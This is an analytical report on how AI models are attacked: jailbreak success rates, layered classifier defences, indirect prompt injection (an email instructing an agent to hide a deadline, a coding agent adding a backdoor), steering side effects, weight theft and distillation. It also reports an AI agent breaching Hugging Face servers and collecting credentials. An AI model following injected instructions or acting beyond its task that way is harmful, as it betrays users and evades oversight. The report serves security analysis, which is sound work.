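*ICON* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) automated the familiar approach of leading up to a harmful request with a conversation that makes it look like legitimate work. The conversation takes three turns. If the target refuses, the program rewords the final request, and if rewording keeps failing, it starts again in a different setting. On 200 harmful requests, ICON succeeded 97% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96.5% against GPT-5.1 and 92.5% against Gemini 3 Pro, all closed models from late 2025. Five queries were enough for 73% of the requests, and the success rate peaked before the program had used 50,000 tokens.

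The threshold for success was low, though. GPT-4o scored each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and 0.25 counted as a success. Average scores on the three models ranged from 0.67 for Gemini to 0.87 for Claude, so many replies scored well above 0.25, but a higher threshold would have lowered the success rates.

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter judge. Its program writes an entire made-up conversation and sends it in one message. The program refined its attempts on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but used only the model's replies. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 5, and the program based new attempts on those that had drawn the highest scores. A score of at least 4, meaning nearly complete instructions, counted as a success. The program succeeded on 40% of 50 requests within ten attempts and on 90% within a hundred.

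The researchers then sent the 40 most successful attacks, unchanged, to closed models. They worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The two studies report very different figures for Claude models. The stricter judge and the newer models probably explain part of the gap. ICON could also revise its prompts after each refusal, whereas the 40 replayed attacks were not adapted to Claude.

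ContextualJailbreak also shows that an attacker can prepare in secret without interpretability. The attacker can practise on an open model, reading only its replies. The target then receives only finished prompts, as in the safety-neuron attack by Dumitrescu and colleagues.

### Whether a surrogate's internals help

Success rates from separate studies are hard to compare because the requests, judges and numbers of attempts differ. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, removed some of these differences by running 19 attacks on the same 100 harmful requests with the same judge. They class five of the attacks as "white-box transferable", meaning that the attacker builds the prompts using a surrogate model's internals. The table covers a selection of the attacks and gives the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt worked.

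| Attack | Surrogate's internals | Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | No | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG | Yes | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | Yes | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| Adaptive | Yes | 15 | 9 | 44 |
| Refusal | No | 5 | 38 | 8 |
| SeqBreak | No | 36 | 98 | 60 |
| TAP | No | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| ReNeLLM | No | 80 | 87 | 12 |
| Plain request | No | 80 | 11 | 9 |

On GPT-4o, attacks that used no model internals did much better than surrogate-built ones. None of the five surrogate-built attacks exceeded 16%, while Refusal, which only constrains how the model may word its answer, reached 38% with a third as many attempts. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are more mixed. Adaptive beat every attack without internals except SeqBreak, which had more than twice as many attempts.

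Extra attempts alone do not explain SeqBreak's 98% success rate on GPT-4o, since a plain request succeeded only 11% of the time even with 80 attempts. Extra attempts could matter more for attacks that try several different disguises.

The comparison is limited because both closed models are old and the attacks built with a surrogate did not use a refusal direction or any other finding about how models represent refusal. Luo and Han therefore measured how much a surrogate's internals help an attacker in general, which is not quite the same as how much interpretability helps.

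Interpretability helps most clearly when the attacker holds the open model that the target was built from, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Dumitrescu and colleagues also used safety neurons to improve an attack on a closed model. But both gains are relative to an unguided version of the same attack. A state deciding how to attack a rival would want to know whether the guided version beats the best attack that doesn't use the model's internals.

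There is little evidence on whether attacks guided by a model's internals work better than attacks that need no internals. Dumitrescu and colleagues' guided attack did about as well as Puzzler, which needs no internals, but the two were tested in separate experiments. The guided attack looks worse against Claude models, succeeding 32% to 52% of the time on Claude 4.5 Haiku, while ICON reached 97% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model of the same generation. That gap may be misleading too, because the guided attack had five prepared tries, while ICON could keep revising its prompts in response to the target.

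None of these studies compares an interpretability-guided attack with the best black-box attacks on a current flagship model, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts. Interpretability might still offer an advantage, but it would have to be a modest one against models on which black-box attacks already succeed more than 90% of the time. It would have the most room to help against better-defended models.

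### What layered defences change

Most hosted services supplement the model's own refusals with classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that read the user's request, the reply or both and block what looks harmful. Publicly available classifiers missed most of ICON's prompts. Two versions of Meta's Llama Guard flagged 5% and 9%, and WildGuard flagged 42.5%. Luo and Han found that no single defence was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness.

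The leading companies' own defences are harder to beat. According to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, testers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences and found some narrower jailbreaks, but no universal one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help (CNAS, 2026).

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS writes that closed models had been difficult to jailbreak until then because attackers could not access their internal parameters. If so, attackers' lack of access to the weights protected these models for a time, but they did not need the weights to overcome that protection.

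Defences have nevertheless made jailbreaks slower. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team, reported that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The team still broke every system it tested. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the same team takes about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

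Newer Claude models show the same trend. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, a company that runs an AI bug bounty. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model that Anthropic released in June 2026. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN had finished testing it.

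*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in more depth, using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and attacks that adapted to the target's replies did best. An attacker who wants to prepare everything on a surrogate model and send one finished prompt is therefore at a disadvantage.

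### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but it had much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* attributed the order to a reported method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both down for everyone.

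The method came from researchers at Amazon, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it consisted of prompting. Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026) gives the details from a review by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to read Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts by hand. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate flaws in other people's software.

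These accounts mention no weights, activations or surrogate. Anyone with an account could have made the same requests.

The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Moussouris also judged the technique to be ordinary defensive work, and about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

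Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the government's side. An official argued that Mythos had set a new bar for national security threats and that other companies' models did not surpass it. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the report when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted such a drawback, writing that any attempt at a fix "would only weaken the model for defense".

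A second claim against Fable 5 also relied on prompts. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had announced a jailbreak that used several AI agents to write the prompts. Anthropic denied that it was a jailbreak, saying that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. It added that its classifiers are separate from the model, so, in SecurityWeek's summary, "overcoming the model's refusals does not disable these critical safeguards".

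This separation limits what an attacker can gain from interpretability. Even if an attacker found text that suppressed Fable 5's refusals as completely as directional ablation does, that text would still have to get past the classifiers.

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do. The success rates in jailbreak studies do not measure this. A state that already has capable open-weight models would gain nothing from a jailbreak that only extracts help those models can already give.

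### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A jailbreak gets the attacker help from the rival's system, but the system goes on working for its owner. Indirect prompt injection can turn the system against its owner. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) will read while working for somebody else. The attacker needs no account with the service.

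*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. In other cases, a programming agent asked to fix a bug adds a backdoor to the software.

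These cases come from a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, working through a web page that concealed the models' names. An attack generally counted only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final message gave the user no sign of it.

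Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8% on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models falling within that range. These rates look much lower than jailbreak rates that count a request as answered if any of several attempts works. In the main rounds, participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

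Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a well-defended model usually worked on other models too, but few that beat a weak model worked on a strong one. ICON's jailbreaks fit this pattern, since 95.9% of those developed on Claude also worked on GPT-4o. A state preparing to attack a guarded model may therefore get better practice from a well-defended commercial model than from an open-weight one, even though it can inspect only the open-weight model's internals.

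Attacks that don't use a model's internals can also work across many scenarios and models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the scenarios and on nine models.

The conditions mostly favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could try again as often as they liked. A foreign state would have to guess most of this about a rival's internal system. It would also have to get its text in front of the agent, which is easy if the agent reads public web pages but not if it reads only classified reports. The researchers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made them easier to fool. However, each attack had only one turn in which to work.

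The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. When the researchers reran the attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition shows that people can subvert some of the best closed models through text alone and hide the attack from the user. It did not test whether activation-guided injections, such as those in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection*, would have done better than the participants' own.

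### When the owner does the steering

When a model's owner uses activation steering, it can also help outsiders who have no access to the model's internals. Developers may add a steering vector to make their model more helpful or to control the format of its answers. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the model easier to jailbreak.

The researchers used three older open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and computed two kinds of steering vector from harmless examples. One made the models more compliant, which cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. The other made them write their answers in JSON, a format that other software can read. The simulated attackers could not see or change the vectors and only exchanged text with the steered models.

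Steering made the models answer more harmful requests, even when the requests were undisguised. With the compliance vector, Llama 3 answered 38.5% of harmful requests, up from 2%. With the JSON vector, which had nothing to do with safety, Llama 2 answered 11.5%, up from 0%. Steering also made automated jailbreaks more successful. The table gives their success rates on Llama 2.

| Jailbreak method | Harmful requests tested | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
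|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |

PAIR's gain from the JSON vector is only two extra successes in 50 requests, which could be chance. The CoP results are much more reliable.

Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that a vector computed for one purpose can also have a component along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In the toy model used earlier, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a harmful request with the activations (4, 7, 3) extended 8 along it. Suppose the developer's formatting vector is (−2, −1, 4). Most of its length is in the third number, which doesn't affect refusal, but its component along the refusal direction is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−1) + 0 × 4 = −2. Adding the vector twice changes the activations to (0, 5, 11), which extend 4 along the refusal direction.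 That is closer to the harmless average of 2.8 than to the harmful average of 7.8, so the model may treat the request as harmless.

The researchers found signs of this in the real models. Steering with either vector moved about 60% of harmful requests to the harmless side in a two-dimensional plot of one late layer's activations, though such plots distort distances, so the exact share means little. Steering also changed predictions most at the first few tokens of a reply, where a model usually begins either to refuse or to help.

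An attacker can benefit from this without knowing any interpretability, because the same jailbreaks work more often. But the attacker can't create the weakness, and the experiments covered only small models without classifiers. The owner can also reduce the weakness. When Xiong and colleagues included harmful requests among the examples used to compute the compliance vector, the steered models resisted attacks better and stayed as helpful on harmless requests. They recommend that developers repeat their safety tests whenever they change a steering vector, its strength or the layers where they add it.

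## How rivals come to hold weights or close copies

Almost every attack that uses interpretability starts from a copy of some model's weights. The threat to a rival's guarded model therefore depends on which copies an attacker can get and how closely they match that model. An attacker can download weights, steal them, or train an imitation on the target's answers. They can also try to change the model the rival runs.

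### Open release

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has third-rung access to it. This helps some states more than others, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading US companies keep their best models closed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, and claimed it performed nearly as well as the best US models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

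An American researcher can therefore look for the refusal direction in a leading Chinese model, and several of the studies described earlier did so with Alibaba's Qwen models. A Chinese researcher can do the same with Llama, Gemma or gpt-oss, but not with Claude or OpenAI's flagship models. But a downloaded model is only a surrogate for a copy that somebody else runs, and the two match exactly only if that copy uses the published weights unchanged.

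Some organisations apparently do run open-weight models unchanged, even for sensitive work. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a US company that runs the main website for sharing models, suffered a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. An intruder who guessed that choice could have experimented on identical weights to find text that would mislead the analysis when planted in the logs.

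Developers of military tools in China and the United States have also built on Llama, an American model whose weights either side could download. In 2024, researchers from institutes that included China's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on a 13-billion-weight Llama model. The same year, the US contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for national security work.

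A public base model is a good surrogate for a private model fine-tuned from it because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. The toy model with weights 2 and 3 turned the inputs 1 and 4 into 14. If fine-tuning moves the weights to 2.1 and 2.9, the same inputs give 2.1 × 1 + 2.9 × 4 = 13.7. The new activation is close to the old one and has the same role in the calculation. This similarity helps explain why jailbreaks built on an open model often worked on Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned versions. A refusal direction will probably carry over for the same reason. An owner could keep secret which base model it used, but Chang and colleagues' fingerprinting method suggests that a determined outsider might identify it.

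### Models with their refusals removed

People who want an open model without refusals rarely need to edit one themselves. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, found 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers.

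These models are very hard to withdraw because even if Hugging Face deletes an original, copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so a site could slow their spread by acting against a few accounts, but it couldn't recall what users had already downloaded.

The survey also suggests how much interpretability contributed in practice. Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how transformers work or a suitable set of training examples. Then a free tool automated the removal of refusal directions. Producers published about 89 originals a month before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Arditi and colleagues had expected their method to lower the bar only marginally, but many more people used it once it was packaged as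 a tool.

Chinese base models rose from 1% of new uploads in the survey in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to the wide use of Qwen, because most of the leading producers still worked mainly with Western models.

An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models raise that average (the tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million), so a typical model had far fewer downloads. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models as breaking its content policy.

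Most of this activity has little to do with states. In 10a Labs' survey, 41% of the entries were models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. The firm also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used uncensored models, and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. A government that wants an unrestricted open model can make one in an afternoon.

### Theft

Stealing weights that their owner meant to keep private also gives an attacker third-rung access. The standard analysis, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) from the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, paying bribes, placing a recruit inside the company and staging armed break-ins. Some are cheap, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote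 control of a device.

RAND then defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
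| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A foreign government that badly wanted a rival's best model would mount an operation that only SL5 could stop. AI companies seem to be well short of that. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, since, as the speaker stressed, companies don't publish their security levels. RAND still uses the same levels for weights in Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues' *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

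The size of the files gives owners some protection. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, which makes copying them slow and easier to notice, and its SL4 design includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights first could cut the time needed to smuggle them out from months to days. For example, a thief who can move 20 gigabytes a day unnoticed needs 100 days to steal a two-terabyte model, but only five if they can compress it to a twentieth of its size. The paper also considers hidden watermarks, which could help an owner trace a stolen copy but not recover it.

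A thief who obtains a model's weights needs little else to run it. RAND lists only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Running GPT-4 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens in 2024, compared with a reported $78 million to train it.

### Known leaks

In the confirmed cases so far, people with legitimate access leaked models that the developers had already shared with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta began accepting applications from researchers who wanted to use LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Soon after, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to all the models, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. ZME Science's *Facebook's GPT rival was leaked* called it the first public leak of a major company's proprietary generative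 model.

The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-weight model on Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that it belonged to the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. It was an older Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2, but The Decoder reported that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark.

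RAND counts these as one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta was a leading developer, but no theft of the weights of a closed flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has been publicly confirmed. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

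A spy might also prefer a model that nobody outside the company can use. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argue that the main danger to US interests is the theft of internal models, which are more advanced than the public ones. Internal models are also the hardest to access. Outsiders can't send them jailbreak prompts or train an imitation on their answers, so they would have to break in or recruit an insider.

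A stolen copy is the best possible surrogate for the original, because the thief doesn't have to guess whether attacks that work on it will transfer, as they would with a different model. But the thief can test attacks against the owner's separate classifiers only by stealing those too, and inputs developed on the copy might stop working once the owner updates the model.

### Imitating a model through its interface

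Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, requires only first-rung access. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading US developers forbid customers from distilling their models to build competitors.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusations against each company.

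| Company | Models it allegedly targeted | When | What it allegedly took |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Since late 2024 | Answers collected in organised campaigns |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT | From mid-2025 | Millions of exchanges, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Answers used to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, among others | Not given | Step-by-step reasoning and training data |
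| StepFun | Not given | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Reasoning and coding ability |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens |

The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

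Anthropic had already made similar accusations in February 2026, when its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. It moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*.

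A larger campaign followed. In a letter dated June 10, Anthropic told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Reuters reported the figures in a story carried by Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day but only 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. The questions concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, so they would not have looked like jailbreak attempts either.

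Anthropic competes with these companies and has asked the US government to act against them, so its account is not neutral. But according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers also saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024.

Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patent applications. They found that several institutions with military links had used the outputs of US models to train their own systems, SiliconANGLE reports.

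### Why an imitation has different weights

Two models can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. Suppose one toy model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies by 1 and then by 6. Their outputs match for every input, so nobody could tell them apart by outputs alone. Given an input of 5, both output 30, but the activation between the two steps is 10 in the first model and 5 in the second. Adding a steering vector of 4 at that point changes the first model's output to 42 and the second's to 54.

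Real models have billions of weights, and a vast number of different weight settings can produce similar answers. The imitator also normally starts from a model it has pretrained itself and can compare answers only on the questions it asked, so even the behaviour matches only approximately. A refusal direction found in the imitation therefore may not match one in the original model.

Distillation therefore leaves the attacker on the first rung with respect to the target, but it provides a better surrogate, as Angell and colleagues found. If the US accusations are correct, the published Kimi and Qwen models may already share some weaknesses with Claude and GPT, and anyone could download them to check. The transfer studies described earlier did not test whether they do.

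The accused companies seem to have wanted competitive products, not a way to attack Claude. But for a state that wants help from a rival's model, distillation can partly replace both theft and jailbreaking. A distilled model refuses only what its new owner trains it to refuse. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained in an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they make. He wrote that these models perform comparably to the originals "on select benchmarks", not that they equal them overall.

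Developers can block suspicious accounts, but imitators can get around this. The agencies described requests routed through cloud providers and resellers, and operators who automatically switched routes when a company blocked one. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies' efforts to detect misuse in general had "mixed success". New leaks also appear. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI feature that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which might make distillation cheaper.

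The agencies also suggest that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This is counter-AI in the strict sense, because it is meant to make a rival's system worse by feeding it bad training data. The defender needs no access to the rival's model. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

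### Recovering actual weights through the interface

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how outsiders extracted the actual last-layer weights of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

Their attack exploits a mismatch in size. The last layer takes a vector of a few thousand activations, *h*, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, *W*, to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens:

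*z* = *Wh*

The 100,000 scores in *z* are all computed from the few thousand numbers in *h*, so an attacker who collects the scores for enough different prompts can work out how many numbers *h* contains and nearly determine *W*.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a single activation before the last layer, whose weights are (1, 2, 3). One prompt produces the activation 2 and the scores (2, 4, 6). Another produces the activation 5 and the scores (5, 10, 15). An attacker who sees only the scores can tell that both sets are multiples of (1, 2, 3), so the last layer must have just one activation as input. But the attacker can't tell whether the weights are (1, 2, 3) and the first activation was 2, or the weights are (2, 4, 6) and the first activation was 1. Because of the same ambiguity in a full-sized model, the attacker recovers *WG*, where *W* is the last layer's weight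 matrix and *G* is an unknown square matrix that mixes its columns. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can recover *W* exactly from a standard transformer.

The researchers also found the length of *h* in GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

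The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, one of the open models Carlini and colleagues used to check their method, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, about 0.4% of the total. Their attack needed second-rung access because it relied on token probabilities and a setting that let customers adjust them. After they warned OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their interfaces, which made the attack harder or more expensive.

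In principle the method could have done more for interpretability than one would expect from the 0.4%. An attacker who knows *WG* can calculate the target's final activations from outside, using a full set of scores, though still subject to the same unknown mixing. But this doesn't let the attacker change the activations, and Armstrong and colleagues' maps between models worked badly at the last layer.

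Carlini and colleagues thought future work might extend the attack to other layers. The methods then available for reconstructing entire networks did not scale to commercial language models, which are far larger than any network those methods had recovered and contain components they could not handle.

### Changing the model a rival runs

RAND limited its analysis to theft, copying and mimicry, and excluded attacks on a model's integrity. Its five levels therefore don't measure protection against an intruder who tries to alter the running copy, though many of its measures against theft would also hinder that intruder.

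The Hugging Face break-in is a useful case because the company distributes models to many others. An AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. This was ordinary hacking and did not require interpretability. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models. OpenAI later announced that its models were behind the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

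An intruder with write access to a rival's model would have several simpler ways to sabotage it than steering. They could rewrite the system prompt, fine-tune the model, replace it, or change its answers before users see them. Steering's advantage is that it requires little data. Someone stealing the weights has to copy out terabytes, whereas a steering vector for a residual stream of 8,192 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes, so limits on outgoing data would not stop it. But a new system prompt can be even smaller. The intruder would also have to compute the vector from the target's own activations, either on the rival's machines or in a stolen copy, so they would already have got past the defences that matter.

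Owners can check for tampering. RAND's SL3 design includes frequent comparisons between a system and a trusted baseline. A similar check on the weight files would reveal even a single altered weight, however the intruder chose it. It would miss a steering vector added while the model was running, because the files would be unchanged. To catch that, the owner would also have to check the software that runs the model.

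A state could instead try to get its rival to install altered weights. This would be difficult if the rival trains its own models, but many organisations download theirs from strangers. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the people who removed models' safeguards also redistributed models, so a user who downloads a repackaged copy often has to trust both the person who edited it and the person who compressed it.

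Attackers have exploited this trust without altering any weights. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer reported a Hugging Face upload that posed as an OpenAI release and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The upload logged 244,000 downloads before it was removed, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026), though a download count doesn't show how many computers were infected. The malicious code was in a file that came with the model, according to Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*. HiddenLayer found six more uploads with almost identical code.

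Interpretability could help a saboteur prepare altered weights, since Arditi and colleagues' edit can be built into them permanently. But that edit changes how the model responds to every harmful request, so a rival who ran a standard safety test would probably notice. A saboteur would want a model that passes such tests and fails later in particular circumstances, and fine-tuning on chosen examples is a more natural way to make one. With either method, persuading the rival to install the altered model is harder than making it.

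## What security researchers conclude about publishing such findings

Anyone can read the papers on refusal directions and steering vectors, and nobody can withdraw them if a closed model's weights leak later. Security researchers have written a good deal about whether publishing research helps attackers, but mostly about attacks on AI in general and only occasionally about interpretability.

### What knowledge of the target is worth

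RAND has run experiments on how much an attacker gains from knowing the target. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined a US military system that searches for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and intercepted communications, while the enemy tries to hide the asset by fooling the AI. They concluded that many such attacks are impractical, partly because they require too much knowledge of the system and partly because the attacker has no workable way to deliver them.

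For cameras, delivering the attack was the larger obstacle. The researchers trained a small network that classified photographs with 73% accuracy, then altered the photographs to fool it. They varied how much information the attacker had. An attacker without the weights had to build the attack on a surrogate model.

| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
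| The weights | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 63 | 10% |
| The design only | 58 | 15% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

Having the weights was worth only ten percentage points more than having nothing. Either attack would have made the network useless to its owner.

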